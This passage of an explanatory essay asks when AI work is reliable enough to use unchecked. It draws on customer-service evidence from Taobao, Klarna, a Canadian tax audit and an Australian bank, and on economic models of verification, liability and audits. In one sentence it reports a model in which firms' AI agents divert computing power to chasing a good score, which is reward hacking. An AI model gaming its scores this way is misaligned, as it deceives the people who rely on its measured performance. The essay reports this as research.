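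These are all anecdotes, and people are more likely to retell a story about terrible service than one about a call that went fine. In 2023, Luu wrote that companies had cut their customer service departments to a minimum and mostly replaced them with AI, but he gave no figures.

### How good is human customer service?

An official audit of the Canadian tax agency's call centres found service at least as bad as any in Luu's stories. Auditors made 167 test calls between February and May 2025, according to Wealth Professional's *Tax filing preparation body slams CRA following scathing auditor general report*. The Canadian broadcaster CJME reports that staff accurately answered only 17% of questions about individual taxes and 54% of those about business taxes or benefits.

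Callers also had trouble reaching an agent. The agency aims to answer 65% of calls within 15 minutes, but it answered 18% that quickly in 2024–25 and 5% in June 2025, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency's contact centres* (2025). The average wait for an agent was 31 minutes.

An AI that answered half of the individual tax questions correctly would be about three times as accurate as these employees, but it would still be a bad source of tax advice. So Luu is right that AI can match some existing services without being very good. But one agency can't represent all call centres, and tax questions are harder than questions about a late parcel.

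The audit also shows how such poor service can continue. The auditors found that the agency seemed to care more about whether staff kept to their schedules than whether they answered accurately. Callers who get a wrong answer probably don't know it, or they wouldn't have needed to call. They can't switch to another agency, and a tax lawyer told CJME that people who file incorrectly because of the agency's advice have no legal recourse. The agency therefore has little to lose from a wrong answer, whether a person or an AI gives it.

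### An experiment with 680,000 chats

The best comparison here of AI and human customer service comes from Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 680,676 chats from August 2024, involving 647 customer service workers. One of the researchers works for Alibaba.

For the first two weeks, people handled every chat. Then 302 randomly chosen workers began supervising an AI agent, which answered customers with standard problems. These workers still handled all other chats themselves, and the remaining 345 worked without the agent.

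The researchers measured quality by customer ratings and repeat contacts. Customers could rate a chat from 1 to 5, and they rated about 17% of chats. A repeat contact was one where a customer came back about the same problem within seven days.

The human service was far from perfect. People handled more than 98% of the chats, yet 43% of all chats led to a repeat contact, and the average rating was 3.57. The workers had an incentive to do well because their pay included a quality bonus.

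On the standard problems, the AI agent and its supervisors together finished chats 16.8% faster than people working without AI. Repeat contacts didn't change detectably, but customer ratings fell by 0.41 points. A company that looked only at speed and repeat contacts would miss this drop and conclude that the AI was good enough.

The AI finished only 35% of its chats alone. In the others, a supervisor took over, either because a monitoring program raised an alarm or because the supervisor chose to step in. Wang and colleagues matched each group with similar chats that people had handled from the start:

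| How the chat went | Share of AI's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |
| Program detected a problem beyond the AI's ability | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
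| Program detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |

Wang and colleagues think customers gave the AI low ratings because of how it communicated, since it seemed to solve as many problems as people did. But equal rates of repeat contact could hide a difference in how many problems were solved, because customers who give up don't make contact again either. A follow-up survey of customers who didn't come back could show whether more of them gave up after dealing with the AI.

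When the program handed over a frustrated customer, supervisors answered more slowly and wrote fewer messages than in other takeovers. They also made less effort to find out what was wrong or suggest a solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that the supervisors saw these chats as lost causes, because the program usually flagged them late. Supervisors who stepped in unprompted did so earlier, and the ratings fell less.

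The matching makes the damage in the frustrated group look worse than it was, because that group contains only customers who became upset, while the matched chats include people who stayed calm. The chats the AI finished alone have the opposite bias, because they exclude chats in which something visibly went wrong. The 0.41-point fall has neither bias, because it covers all the standard chats and comes from comparing randomly assigned workers.

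### Did the lower ratings matter to Alibaba?

Alibaba gave the agent to all its customer service workers the day after the experiment ended. This fits Luu's claim that companies will accept somewhat worse service if it saves labour.

But the company's overall service didn't clearly get worse. Workers with AI switched between conversations less often and paid more attention to the chats they handled themselves. Ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points. Those chats made up 94% of the total, so the average rating across all chats didn't change detectably. The average chat was also 3.2% shorter. Customers with standard problems had a worse experience, while the others had a slightly better one.

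A Taobao customer with a missing parcel can't ask another company's support staff to find it. They can shop elsewhere next time, but a study that follows them for seven days is unlikely to detect the switch.

The AI could do only a small part of the work at the time of the experiment. Standard problems made up 5.8% of chats, and of those sent to the AI, it finished about 35% without help. Even if Alibaba had sent it every standard chat, the AI would have finished only about 2% of all chats alone (0.058 × 0.35). Models have improved a great deal since August 2024, so a current system would probably finish many more.

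Surveys of customers are harder to interpret. In a Qualtrics survey reported by RetailWire, about 20% of people who had used AI customer service said they got no benefit from it, four times the rate for uses of AI in general. But people usually contact customer service when something has gone wrong, so it isn't fair to compare it with uses like asking a chatbot for a recipe. It would be better to compare it with how often human agents fail to help. At Taobao, more than two in five customers came back with the same problem.

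### What happened at Klarna

The Swedish payments company Klarna has made statements that don't fit very well with either the popular story that it replaced customer service staff with AI or the one that it regretted doing so.

In February 2024, Klarna announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. According to the press release, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, down from 11.

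In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how the company organised the work, and that the result was "lower quality". He wanted customers always to be able to speak to a person. Many people took this to mean that the AI had failed and that Klarna was rehiring its old staff.

But the Bloomberg interview, carried in The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), describes a much smaller change. Klarna had started a pilot with two new human agents who worked remotely and chose when to log in. It hoped eventually to replace its few thousand outsourced agents with workers like these. Klarna had outsourced more work during the same cost-cutting, so the "lower quality" may have come from the outsourced agents as well as the AI.

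Siemiatkowski soon clarified his remarks, and March (2025) concluded in a trade press article, *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, that the company was not retreating. Later that year, Klarna said its assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700.

An analyst quoted by the trade publication CX Dive said Klarna's customers complained that its assistant gave generic answers and couldn't deal with complicated questions. Klarna maintained that satisfaction with the assistant was "on-par" with that for human agents.

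Both can be true, because an AI assistant tends to get the easier questions. Suppose two-thirds of questions are easy and one-third are hard:

| | Satisfied, easy questions | Satisfied, hard questions | Satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People answer everything | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| AI answers easy questions, people answer hard ones | 80% | 60% | 73% |

The AI satisfies 80% of its customers, which equals the old human average and is well above the 60% that the remaining staff now achieve. Yet it does worse than people did on the same questions, and overall satisfaction has fallen. Klarna also reported no drop in customer satisfaction after it introduced the assistant, which would rule out this explanation only if the figure includes customers whom the AI passed on to a person. The Taobao study avoids the problem by comparing AI and people on the same kind of question.

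Klarna's customers can leave more easily than taxpayers, because they can usually choose another way to pay. Siemiatkowski cited the company's brand as a reason to guarantee that customers could reach a person. That suggests quality mattered to Klarna, but it isn't evidence that many customers left.

### How many jobs did Klarna's AI replace?

Klarna's figures of 700 and 853 agents are estimates of how many people the company would otherwise need, not counts of people who lost their jobs. Computer Weekly reports that Klarna's own workforce fell from about 5,500 to below 3,000 in the three years to late 2025, and describes this as natural attrition, meaning that people left and Klarna didn't replace them. But CX Dive reports that Klarna laid off customer service representatives.

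Klarna had reasons besides AI to employ fewer people. Its valuation fell from $45.6 billion in 2021 to $6.7 billion in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and it had been cutting costs since then, so it probably would have reduced its staff somewhat without AI. Yet its quarterly revenue more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, and a growing company normally needs more people to answer customers. AI may well have let Klarna grow without them, but we can't tell from the staff numbers alone how much of the reduction AI caused.

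### The Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a decision to cut jobs, but the published reasons concern the amount of work rather than the AI's answers. In June 2025, the bank introduced a voice bot that asked callers what they needed and passed them to a suitable specialist if needed, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In July, the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service roles.

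The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls. Staff told their union that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the decision.

A spokesperson told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank apologised and let the employees keep their roles, move to other jobs at the bank or leave with a payment. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that a rise in calls would continue for several months.

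The bank misjudged how many staff it needed, and it could have done so even if the bot had sent every caller to the right person. The 45 roles were about 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact-centre staff, so a small rise in calls could use up all the labour the bot saved. The bot may also have caused some of the extra calls by failing to help people the first time, but neither the bank nor the union published the repeat-contact rates that would show whether it did.

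The union noticed the problem because employees could see it in their working day. If the same number of people had called but more had received bad answers, the staff would have had much less evidence to take to a tribunal. Unhappy customers could not have put quick pressure on the bank either, because changing banks takes more effort than putting up with one annoying call.

The bank was also cutting jobs for reasons other than AI. The 45 roles were half of 90 planned cuts, which the Finance Sector Union's *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring* attributes to both AI and cheaper labour abroad. The union accuses the bank of presenting ordinary cost-cutting as innovation. The union has an interest in saying so, but companies also have an interest in attributing cuts to new technology, because that sounds better to investors than saving on wages.

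### Are call centres employing fewer people?

The workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* compares employment at the end of each quarter with a year earlier. Of the 70 comparisons since 2009, only the latest eight show a fall, and the most recent fall was the largest.

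The decline in call centre jobs began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centre jobs used to grow about as fast as other office jobs. Since the release of ChatGPT, call centre jobs there have stalled or declined while other office jobs have continued to grow. A general slump in office work can't explain the difference, but another change specific to call centres could, such as better self-service websites.

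Call centre companies expect AI to reduce their costs. The chief executive of TaskUs said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%, and TP aims to save €150–170 million a year through AI and other measures. These are plans, and a company may find, as the Commonwealth Bank did, that it still needs the workers it planned to replace.

Workers find the lost jobs hard to replace. In the middle-income countries Revelio Labs studied, half of those who moved on from a call centre went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, software and similar fields, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher.

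### Why the Philippines is still hiring

The Philippines has one of the world's largest call centre industries, and it is still growing. Contact centres and related services there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist JC Punongbayan. That is growth of about 3.7%. The total comes from the industry's own association, as reported in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026), and the association has good reason to present AI as helpful.

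The Philippine and global figures are compatible. If a company closes a call centre with 1,000 employees in the United States and opens one with 800 in Manila, global employment falls while Philippine employment rises. AI may encourage such moves. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when AI makes language less of a barrier. Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist at Cornell, thinks the industry may instead survive because of AI's weaknesses.

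AI can also help workers without replacing them. In one large study of customer support, agents with an AI assistant solved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the gains reached 30% among less experienced agents, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). At the 15% gain, a call centre with a fixed number of problems to solve needs 13% fewer working hours (1 − 1 ÷ 1.15). To keep everyone employed, it has to attract 15% more work, perhaps by charging less.

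AI assistance helps more with some customers than others. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment with 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations. Wang and colleagues summarise that it found faster replies and happier customers in some chats, but poor performance in fixing earlier service failures. Their own study found a similar weakness in chats with customers who were already frustrated.

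The Philippine industry's growth now seems to create fewer jobs than it used to. Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, reports that revenue is still rising while employment growth slows. The wider outsourcing industry, which employs about 1.9 million people, had aimed for 2.5 million workers by 2028, but its best case is now 2.14 million.

Punongbayan warns against blaming AI for the whole difference. The original target, which required employment to grow by about 9.6% a year, was probably unrealistic. The United States is also considering measures to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad, and some clients may be delaying their plans until they know the rules.

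He also points out that employment growth doesn't rule out displacement, because it might have been faster without AI. The people affected may be those who never get hired. He cites a Stanford study of US payroll data through June 2026, in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell behind in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because of weaker hiring. The Stanford researchers present this as an early sign and don't claim that AI caused it. Klarna's workforce also shrank largely because the company didn't fill vacancies, which attracts less attention than layoffs.

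None of these employment figures measures whether AI gave callers good answers. An employer could cut the same number of jobs because AI solved callers' problems or because callers gave up and stopped phoning. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to track both staffing and how many problems were solved, in call centres that adopted AI and in similar ones that hadn't yet.

### Translation and freelance work

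In translation, customers can choose how much human correction to pay for. In light post-editing, a translator corrects only the errors in a machine translation that would mislead or confuse readers, and ignores clumsy phrasing. In full post-editing, the translator revises the text until it reads as well as a person's translation. Light post-editing may be enough for an internal maintenance note, but a customer brochure needs full post-editing. If an advertising slogan depends on a pun, a company may do better to have a person translate it from scratch.

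Some machine translation reaches readers without correction. Research described by Fortune found that automatic translation of eBay listings increased international exports by 17.5%. Few sellers would pay a translator to translate a listing for a second-hand camera, so much of this work probably didn't replace anyone's paid work. Buyers can look at the photographs and choose another listing if the description makes no sense. These listings fit Schneier's argument in *Where AI Provides Value* that AI often needs only to be "good and fast, or adequate and scalable". The export figure measures sales, so it doesn't show how accurate the translations were or what happened to translators' pay.

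In freelance writing and design, unlike in customer service, the client who pays for the work usually also sees it. A client who dislikes an AI-made logo can hire a designer, but callers frustrated by a company's chatbot can't make the company hire more staff. The client may still miss faults that take expertise to find.

The best AI now produces acceptable work on 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, but freelancers may have lost a smaller or larger share of their work. Some clients don't use AI, and some buy extra work because it has become cheaper. Others may replace a freelancer with AI even when the index's judges would reject its work, if they would rather have a mediocre logo for almost nothing than a good one for $200.

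## When does it pay to use AI work without checking it?

Skipping the check on AI work pays when checking would cost more than the harm it prevents. Lijo turns this into a break-even error rate. Suppose a reviewer needs 5 minutes on average to find a fault in a draft that has one, fixing it takes 10 minutes, and a fault that nobody finds costs 10 hours (600 minutes) later. At the start, each minute of checking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding a fault that is there, and each find saves 590 minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the share of faulty drafts is above

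5 ÷ (600 − 10) = 0.85%

A reviewer who follows this rule checks each draft until the chance of a remaining fault falls to 0.85%. If a better AI cuts the share of faulty drafts from 20% to 2%, the reviewer saves about 11.5 minutes a draft, but 0.85% of drafts still go out with a fault. The finished work has fewer faults only when the AI's share of faulty drafts drops below 0.85%, and the reviewer then stops checking altogether. The exact result depends on how quickly checking finds faults. Under other assumptions, the share of missed faults changes somewhat as the AI improves.

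Reviewers also have to know the error rate, and overestimating it does less harm than underestimating it. If they think a fairly unreliable AI is ten times as reliable as it is, they save about 12 minutes a draft, but the extra faults lead to a net loss of 33.5 minutes. If they think it is ten times less reliable than it is, they lose only 7 minutes.

This assumes that whoever decides whether to check cares about the full 600 minutes. If the firm bears only 60 of them and its customers bear the rest, the firm's break-even rate rises to 10% (5 ÷ (60 − 10)). The firm would then not check drafts from an AI that gets 8% of them wrong, although the full 600 minutes would justify about 11 minutes of checking per draft.

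### An employee and an employer with different stakes

The same conflict can arise inside an organisation. In the model in Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, an employee decides whether to delegate work to AI and how hard to check it, while the employer has more to lose from a failure. The values below are the paper's defaults, for an employee of middling efficiency:

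| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| d | Share of tasks the employee delegates | 0 to 1, the employee's choice |
| s | Effort the employee puts into checking | 0 to 1, the employee's choice |
| p_w, p_a | Chance that the employee or the AI gets a task right | 0.75, 0.65 |
| b_W, ℓ_W | Employee's gain from success and loss from failure | 8, 6 |
| b_I, ℓ_I | Employer's gain from success and loss from failure | 14, 12 |
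| β | Employee's efficiency at doing the task | 0.5 |
| α | Employee's ability to check | 0.1 or 1 |
| C_w | Employee's cost of doing a task by hand, 5(1 − β) | 2.5 |
| C_a | Cost of having the AI do it | 0 |
| C_v | Employee's cost of checking | s |
| φ | Chance of catching an AI error, 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 2αs) | Depends on α and s |
| ξ | Share of the employee's costs that the employer bears | 0.3 |

An employee who catches an error redoes the task by hand. The chance of success (P) and the cost (C) are therefore

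P = (1 − d)p_w + d[p_a + (1 − p_a)φp_w]

C = (1 − d)C_w + d[C_a + C_v + (1 − p_a)φC_w]

and the payoffs are

Employee: b_W P − ℓ_W(1 − P) − C

Employer: b_I P − ℓ_I(1 − P) − ξC

If the employee does everything by hand, the employee's payoff is 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0 and the employer's is 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75. If the employee passes on the AI's work unchecked, the employee gets 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1 and the employer gets 14 × 0.65 − 12 × 0.35 = 4.9. The employee prefers to use the AI because it saves all the effort, but the employer is worse off because more tasks fail.

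Whether the employee checks depends on what catching an error is worth. Redoing the task succeeds 75% of the time, and success turns a loss of 6 into a gain of 8. Redoing it is therefore worth 14 × 0.75 = 10.5 on average, or 8 after subtracting the 2.5 it costs. The AI errs on 35% of tasks, so catching every error would be worth 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 per task. At first, each unit of checking effort raises the chance of catching an error by 2α, where α is the employee's checking ability. If α is 0.1, a unit of effort gains at most 2.8 × 0.2 = 0.56 and costs 1, so the employee doesn't check at all.

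With a checking ability of 1, the first bit of effort returns 5.6 per unit. The return falls as the easy errors run out, and the employee stops when it equals the cost:

5.6 ÷ (1 + 2s)² = 1, so s = 0.68

At that effort the employee catches 58% of the AI's errors, and the results are:

| | Success rate | Employee's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| AI, unchecked (ability 0.1) | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
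| AI, checked (ability 1) | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

The same AI thus reduces the employer's payoff by about a quarter with one employee and raises it by about a quarter with the other. An employee of this efficiency starts checking once their ability passes 0.18, but the employer gains from the AI only when that ability is above about 0.37. Between these values, the employee checks too little to make up for the AI's errors.

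Under the same formulas, an employee who is poor at checking prefers unchecked AI to manual work if the AI succeeds more than 57% of the time, but the employer benefits only above 72%. Between these rates, the employee has a good reason to delegate even though the employer has a good reason to object.

These payoffs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a real workplace. Huang and colleagues also fitted the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's help. The AI alone did so in 14. Using the model, the researchers estimated that this clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors. But the drop from 17 cases to 15 could easily be chance, and the researchers had excluded cases in which a clinician overruled a correct AI reading.

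### Why behaviour can change suddenly

In this model, an employee delegates either every task or none. If handing one task to the AI raises the employee's payoff by 1.1, handing over the next raises it by the same amount, so the employee has no reason to stop halfway. A small change in circumstances can therefore switch the employee from delegating everything to delegating nothing, or the reverse.

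Among employees with a checking ability of 0.1, those with an efficiency just above 0.72 do everything by hand, and the employer's payoff is about 7.1. Those just below 0.72 delegate everything without checking, and the payoff drops to 4.9. A tiny change in how tiring the work is could therefore cause a large fall in quality. Real employees may change more gradually, because fitting AI into a job takes effort. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the share of work delegated, some employees delegate only part of it.

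Penalties can have equally uneven effects. For the employee with an ability of 0.1, checking starts to pay only when its first return reaches 1:

0.2 × 0.35 × [(8 + ℓ_W) × 0.75 − 2.5] = 1

Larger penalties for failure mostly lead people who can't find the errors to avoid AI. The employee's personal loss from a failure, ℓ_W, would have to rise from 6 to 14.4 before the employee did any checking. Even then the employee checks very little, and the employer's payoff stays close to 5. At a loss of about 17.3, the employee goes back to manual work, which returns the employer's payoff to 6.75.

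### Why better AI can mean less checking

Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. An employee with an efficiency of 0.8 and a checking ability of 0.1 gets a payoff of 3.5 from doing the work manually. Using the AI would have given the employee 3.1 before the improvement and gives 3.8 after it, so the employee starts delegating without checking. The employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2 because the improved AI is still less accurate than the employee.

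People who are good at checking also have less reason to do it as errors become rarer. For the employee with a checking ability of 1 and an efficiency of 0.5, the formulas give:

| AI's error rate | Checking effort | Share of errors caught | Tasks with a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.68 | 58% | 14.8% |
| 20% | 0.39 | 44% | 11.2% |
| 10% | 0.13 | 21% | 7.9% |
| 5% | 0 | 0% | 5.0% |

The AI's error rate falls by a factor of seven, but the share of tasks with a missed error falls only by a factor of three, because the employee checks less. That is the right choice given what the employee stands to gain, not a sign of laziness or overconfidence. Inattention, which experiments have found in human reviewers, would make the drop in checking steeper.

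In a numerical example in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025), some users do better with a cheap model that makes things up 20% of the time than with an expensive one that does so 13% of the time, because they check the cheap model's work more.

### Losses that fall on outsiders

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar argument to the whole economy. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) They argue that the cost of having AI do a task falls quickly as computing power and data grow, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly, if at all, because it depends on human time and experience. In their model,

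cost of verifying = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

The delay matters because someone remains responsible for the work until its quality is clear. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, whereas an investor may wait years. A firm automates a task when AI is cheaper than a person, and verifies it when that costs less than the firm is willing to spend. This gives four zones:

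| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe industrial zone, such as code with thorough tests | Runaway risk zone, such as long-term strategic advice |
| A person is cheaper than AI | Human artisan zone, such as repairing a leaking pipe | Pure tacit zone, such as judging which young scientist will do great work |

Suppose firms can afford to verify 40% of tasks, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. When AI is cheaper than people for half of all tasks, 20% of tasks are in the safe zone, where firms can afford to check the AI's work, and 30% are in the runaway risk zone, where they can't. When AI becomes cheaper for every task, the zones grow to 40% and 60%. Verified output can therefore grow at the same time as the risk.

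A firm may knowingly use unverified work if it keeps the savings and others suffer most of the harm. Economists call such a cost to outsiders an externality. Catalini and colleagues give the example of software that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw. The developer saves money immediately, and its customers' customers may suffer the break-in. They write the total loss as

X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a

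where L_a is the amount of AI labour in use, s_v is the share of it that people can verify, and τ measures how closely the AI does what people intended, from 0 to 1. With 100 units of AI labour, 40% of it verified and τ at 0.9, the loss is 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 6 units. Ten times as much AI labour under the same conditions would cause ten times the loss.

Firms also have too little reason to develop better ways of checking. The tools and lessons from one firm's checks help its competitors too, but that firm pays the whole cost.

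More verification doesn't necessarily make society better off. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert computing power from useful work to chasing a good score. If every firm spends more on verification, more of the AI's effort goes into useful work, firms compete harder for employees, and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, which strengthens the agents' incentive to chase the score and cancels part of the benefit. But Pinter also finds that society can gain if firms together shift a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification. In Pinter's model, part of the problem is that firms build too much AI for the amount of checking they do.

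### Does checking have to take human time?

Catalini and colleagues' argument depends heavily on the claim that verification can't speed up as much as AI does. The claim is partly true by definition. Once a program can carry out a check, as with a unit test, they count it as part of doing the work, so "verification" covers only what still needs a person. The practical question is how quickly people can turn their judgment into checks that a computer can run. Progress in mathematics with the proof checker Lean shows that this can sometimes happen very fast.

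Catalini and colleagues have a stronger argument about where experts come from. People learn to judge work by doing it, so automating junior jobs may leave fewer capable reviewers later. In their simplified model, if automation halves the practice people get and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves too, and the cost of checking work doubles at a given wage. Hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds has been weaker in occupations exposed to AI, which fits this argument but doesn't yet show that there will be fewer good reviewers. Catalini and colleagues accept that practice on simulated cases could replace some of the lost experience.

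Human checking also doesn't have to grow as fast as AI's output, because a random sample can reveal the error rate of a very large batch. In Lijo's example, a reviewer can stop checking once the error rate is below 0.85%. To be 95% confident of that, an employer needs 352 randomly chosen drafts in a row without a fault, whether the AI writes ten thousand drafts or ten million. The employer has to take a new sample when the AI or the kind of work changes. Sampling is also much less useful for rare, catastrophic faults. Showing that fewer than one draft in a million contains such a fault would take about three million audits that found none, and the auditors would have to be able to recognise one.

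The other way around the limit is to have AI do the checking. Catalini and colleagues agree that this would become extremely cheap, but they expect an AI reviewer to miss the same kinds of errors as the AI it checks. The firm will then record more of its work as verified while the true quality falls.

They represent this danger with a "correlation penalty", which they assume is much greater than 1 but don't measure. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge, which approved far too many freelance projects, is evidence that the problem is real. The penalty must vary a lot with the work, since an AI reviewer that can look up the right answer doesn't depend on its own memory.

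Lijo had an AI review short briefs, each containing nine figures that could be checked against companies' official filings. When its instructions gave the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When they gave a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. The reviewer was able to find the errors, but the false rate led it to check too few figures. An employer could fix that by telling it to check every figure. We can't infer from these results how well an AI would review a strategy memo, which has no filing to check against.

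People's time for checking is a serious limit mainly where it takes years to learn whether the work is right, or where experts can't write down what they look for. For figures, citations and code, much of the checking can scale with the AI.

### When buyers can't tell good work from bad

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for Lemons* how bad products can drive out good ones. His example was used cars. A seller knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon"), but the buyer can't tell and will pay only for average quality. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, so average quality falls, and buyers offer even less.

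The same could happen to suppliers who check their AI's work. Suppose that a sound market report is worth $1,160 to a client and a fault in it costs the client $3,200:

| | Checked report | Unchecked report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault | 5% | 30% |
| Average value to the client | $1,000 | $200 |
| Cost to the supplier | $700 | $50 |

If half the reports on the market are checked and clients can't tell which, a report is worth $600 to them on average. Suppliers who check would lose $100 on each sale at that price, so they stop checking or leave. Clients eventually realise this and pay at most $200. A checked report would have created $300 of value for client and supplier together, while an unchecked one creates $150.

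Suppliers can keep selling checked reports if clients believe that at least 62.5% of reports are checked, because clients will then pay $700 or more. But any supplier could save $650 by skipping the check without telling clients. The risk of losing a good reputation discourages this when clients find out about faults and remember who was responsible, but has little effect when they rarely find out.

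In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people choose among AI systems whose quality is hidden. Participants worked on tasks such as recognising fake hotel reviews and could delegate each decision to one of ten AI systems. Without any information about quality, they used AI too little when few systems were poor and too much when many were. This overuse is worse than Akerlof's theory predicts, because he expected buyers in a market full of lemons to pay less or stay away.

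Seeing each system's accuracy helped people avoid the poor ones, even without information about the quality of its training data. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. Even when participants saw both accuracy and training data quality, they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and their results were about 20% worse than if they had delegated every decision. The researchers set the number of poor systems, so the experiment couldn't show whether good suppliers would leave a real market.

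### Liability and warranties

Liability makes a firm pay for the harm its unchecked work does to others. In Lijo's example, the firm that bore only a tenth of the cost stopped checking once the error rate fell to 10%. If it had to compensate its customers in full, it would keep checking until the rate fell to 0.85%. But this works only if customers trace the harm to the firm. If they trace only one fault in ten, the firm again expects to pay about a tenth of the cost, and courts would have to multiply the damages by ten to have the same effect as full compensation.

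Catalini and colleagues expect strict liability to change what AI companies sell. These companies would compete on whether they can guarantee a result and pay when it goes wrong, as insurers do. This would favour companies with large reserves and good records of past failures, so a few big ones might dominate the market. The prediction is theoretical, and they don't test it against existing liability or insurance markets.

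A warranty is a supplier's own promise to pay for faults. It can separate good suppliers from bad ones because it costs more to keep when the work is bad. In the example of the market reports, checking costs $650 and lowers the chance of a fault by 25 percentage points. For checking to be worthwhile, the supplier has to save more than $650 in warranty payments:

0.25 × share of faults the client notices × payment per fault > $650

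If clients notice every fault, a warranty payment of $2,600 is enough. If they notice half, the payment must be $5,200, and if they notice one in twenty, it must be $52,000 on a report worth $1,000. A warranty that covered just the $3,200 of harm would work only if clients noticed more than 81% of the faults. Warranties therefore work least well when clients miss most faults, which is also when clients need them most.

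### Audits and payment by outcome

An audit can catch skipped checks before a client notices a fault. If an auditor can reliably tell whether the supplier did the checks, inspecting one report in ten makes skipping them unprofitable as long as the penalty is above $6,500 (650 ÷ 0.1). With one audit in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed $65,000, and a small supplier might go bankrupt before paying it. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which checking only some of the work saves money but a contractor who expects few checks may cut corners. The cost of checking can also lead a client to prefer the model whose output is easier to verify, even if another model does better work.

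Employers can reward checking itself if they can observe it. Making employees sign a form to say they have checked would reward them for signing, even if they hadn't checked. In Huang and colleagues' model, a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort lowers the ability at which an employee starts checking from 0.18 to 0.14, so an employee with an ability of 0.1 still doesn't check. Training is often a better investment for such people because it makes each hour of checking more productive.

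With payment by outcome, the client pays for a result, such as a working program or a resolved complaint, and the supplier decides how much to check the work. This gives the supplier a reason to find faults before delivery, but only the faults that affect payment. A chatbot company that earns a fee for every customer who doesn't call back earns the same fee whether it helped the customer or the customer gave up. For a ten-year investment plan, the supplier would have to wait ten years to be paid and could lose the money through bad luck. It would therefore either charge a lot for the risk or ask to be paid based on an earlier, less reliable sign of success.

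## Is AI becoming reliable enough for work where one error is costly?

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step job without an error only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). One that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will do so 98% of the time (0.999²⁰). Both would look dependable in a short test of single steps, even though only the second could reliably do the whole job.

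These figures assume that steps fail independently and that nobody repairs an error along the way. If a program, a person or the agent itself repairs some of the errors before the next step, the 95% agent does much better:

| Share of errors repaired | Success rate per step after repairs | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 36% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 60% |
| 80% | 99% | 82% |
| 98% | 99.9% | 98% |

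An error can be repaired only if somebody notices it while the step can still be undone. An agent that searches for flights on the wrong date can search again, but once it has bought a non-refundable ticket, the money is gone. Employers can make more steps reversible, for example by letting an agent edit a copy of a database and having a person approve the changes.

### What reliability means

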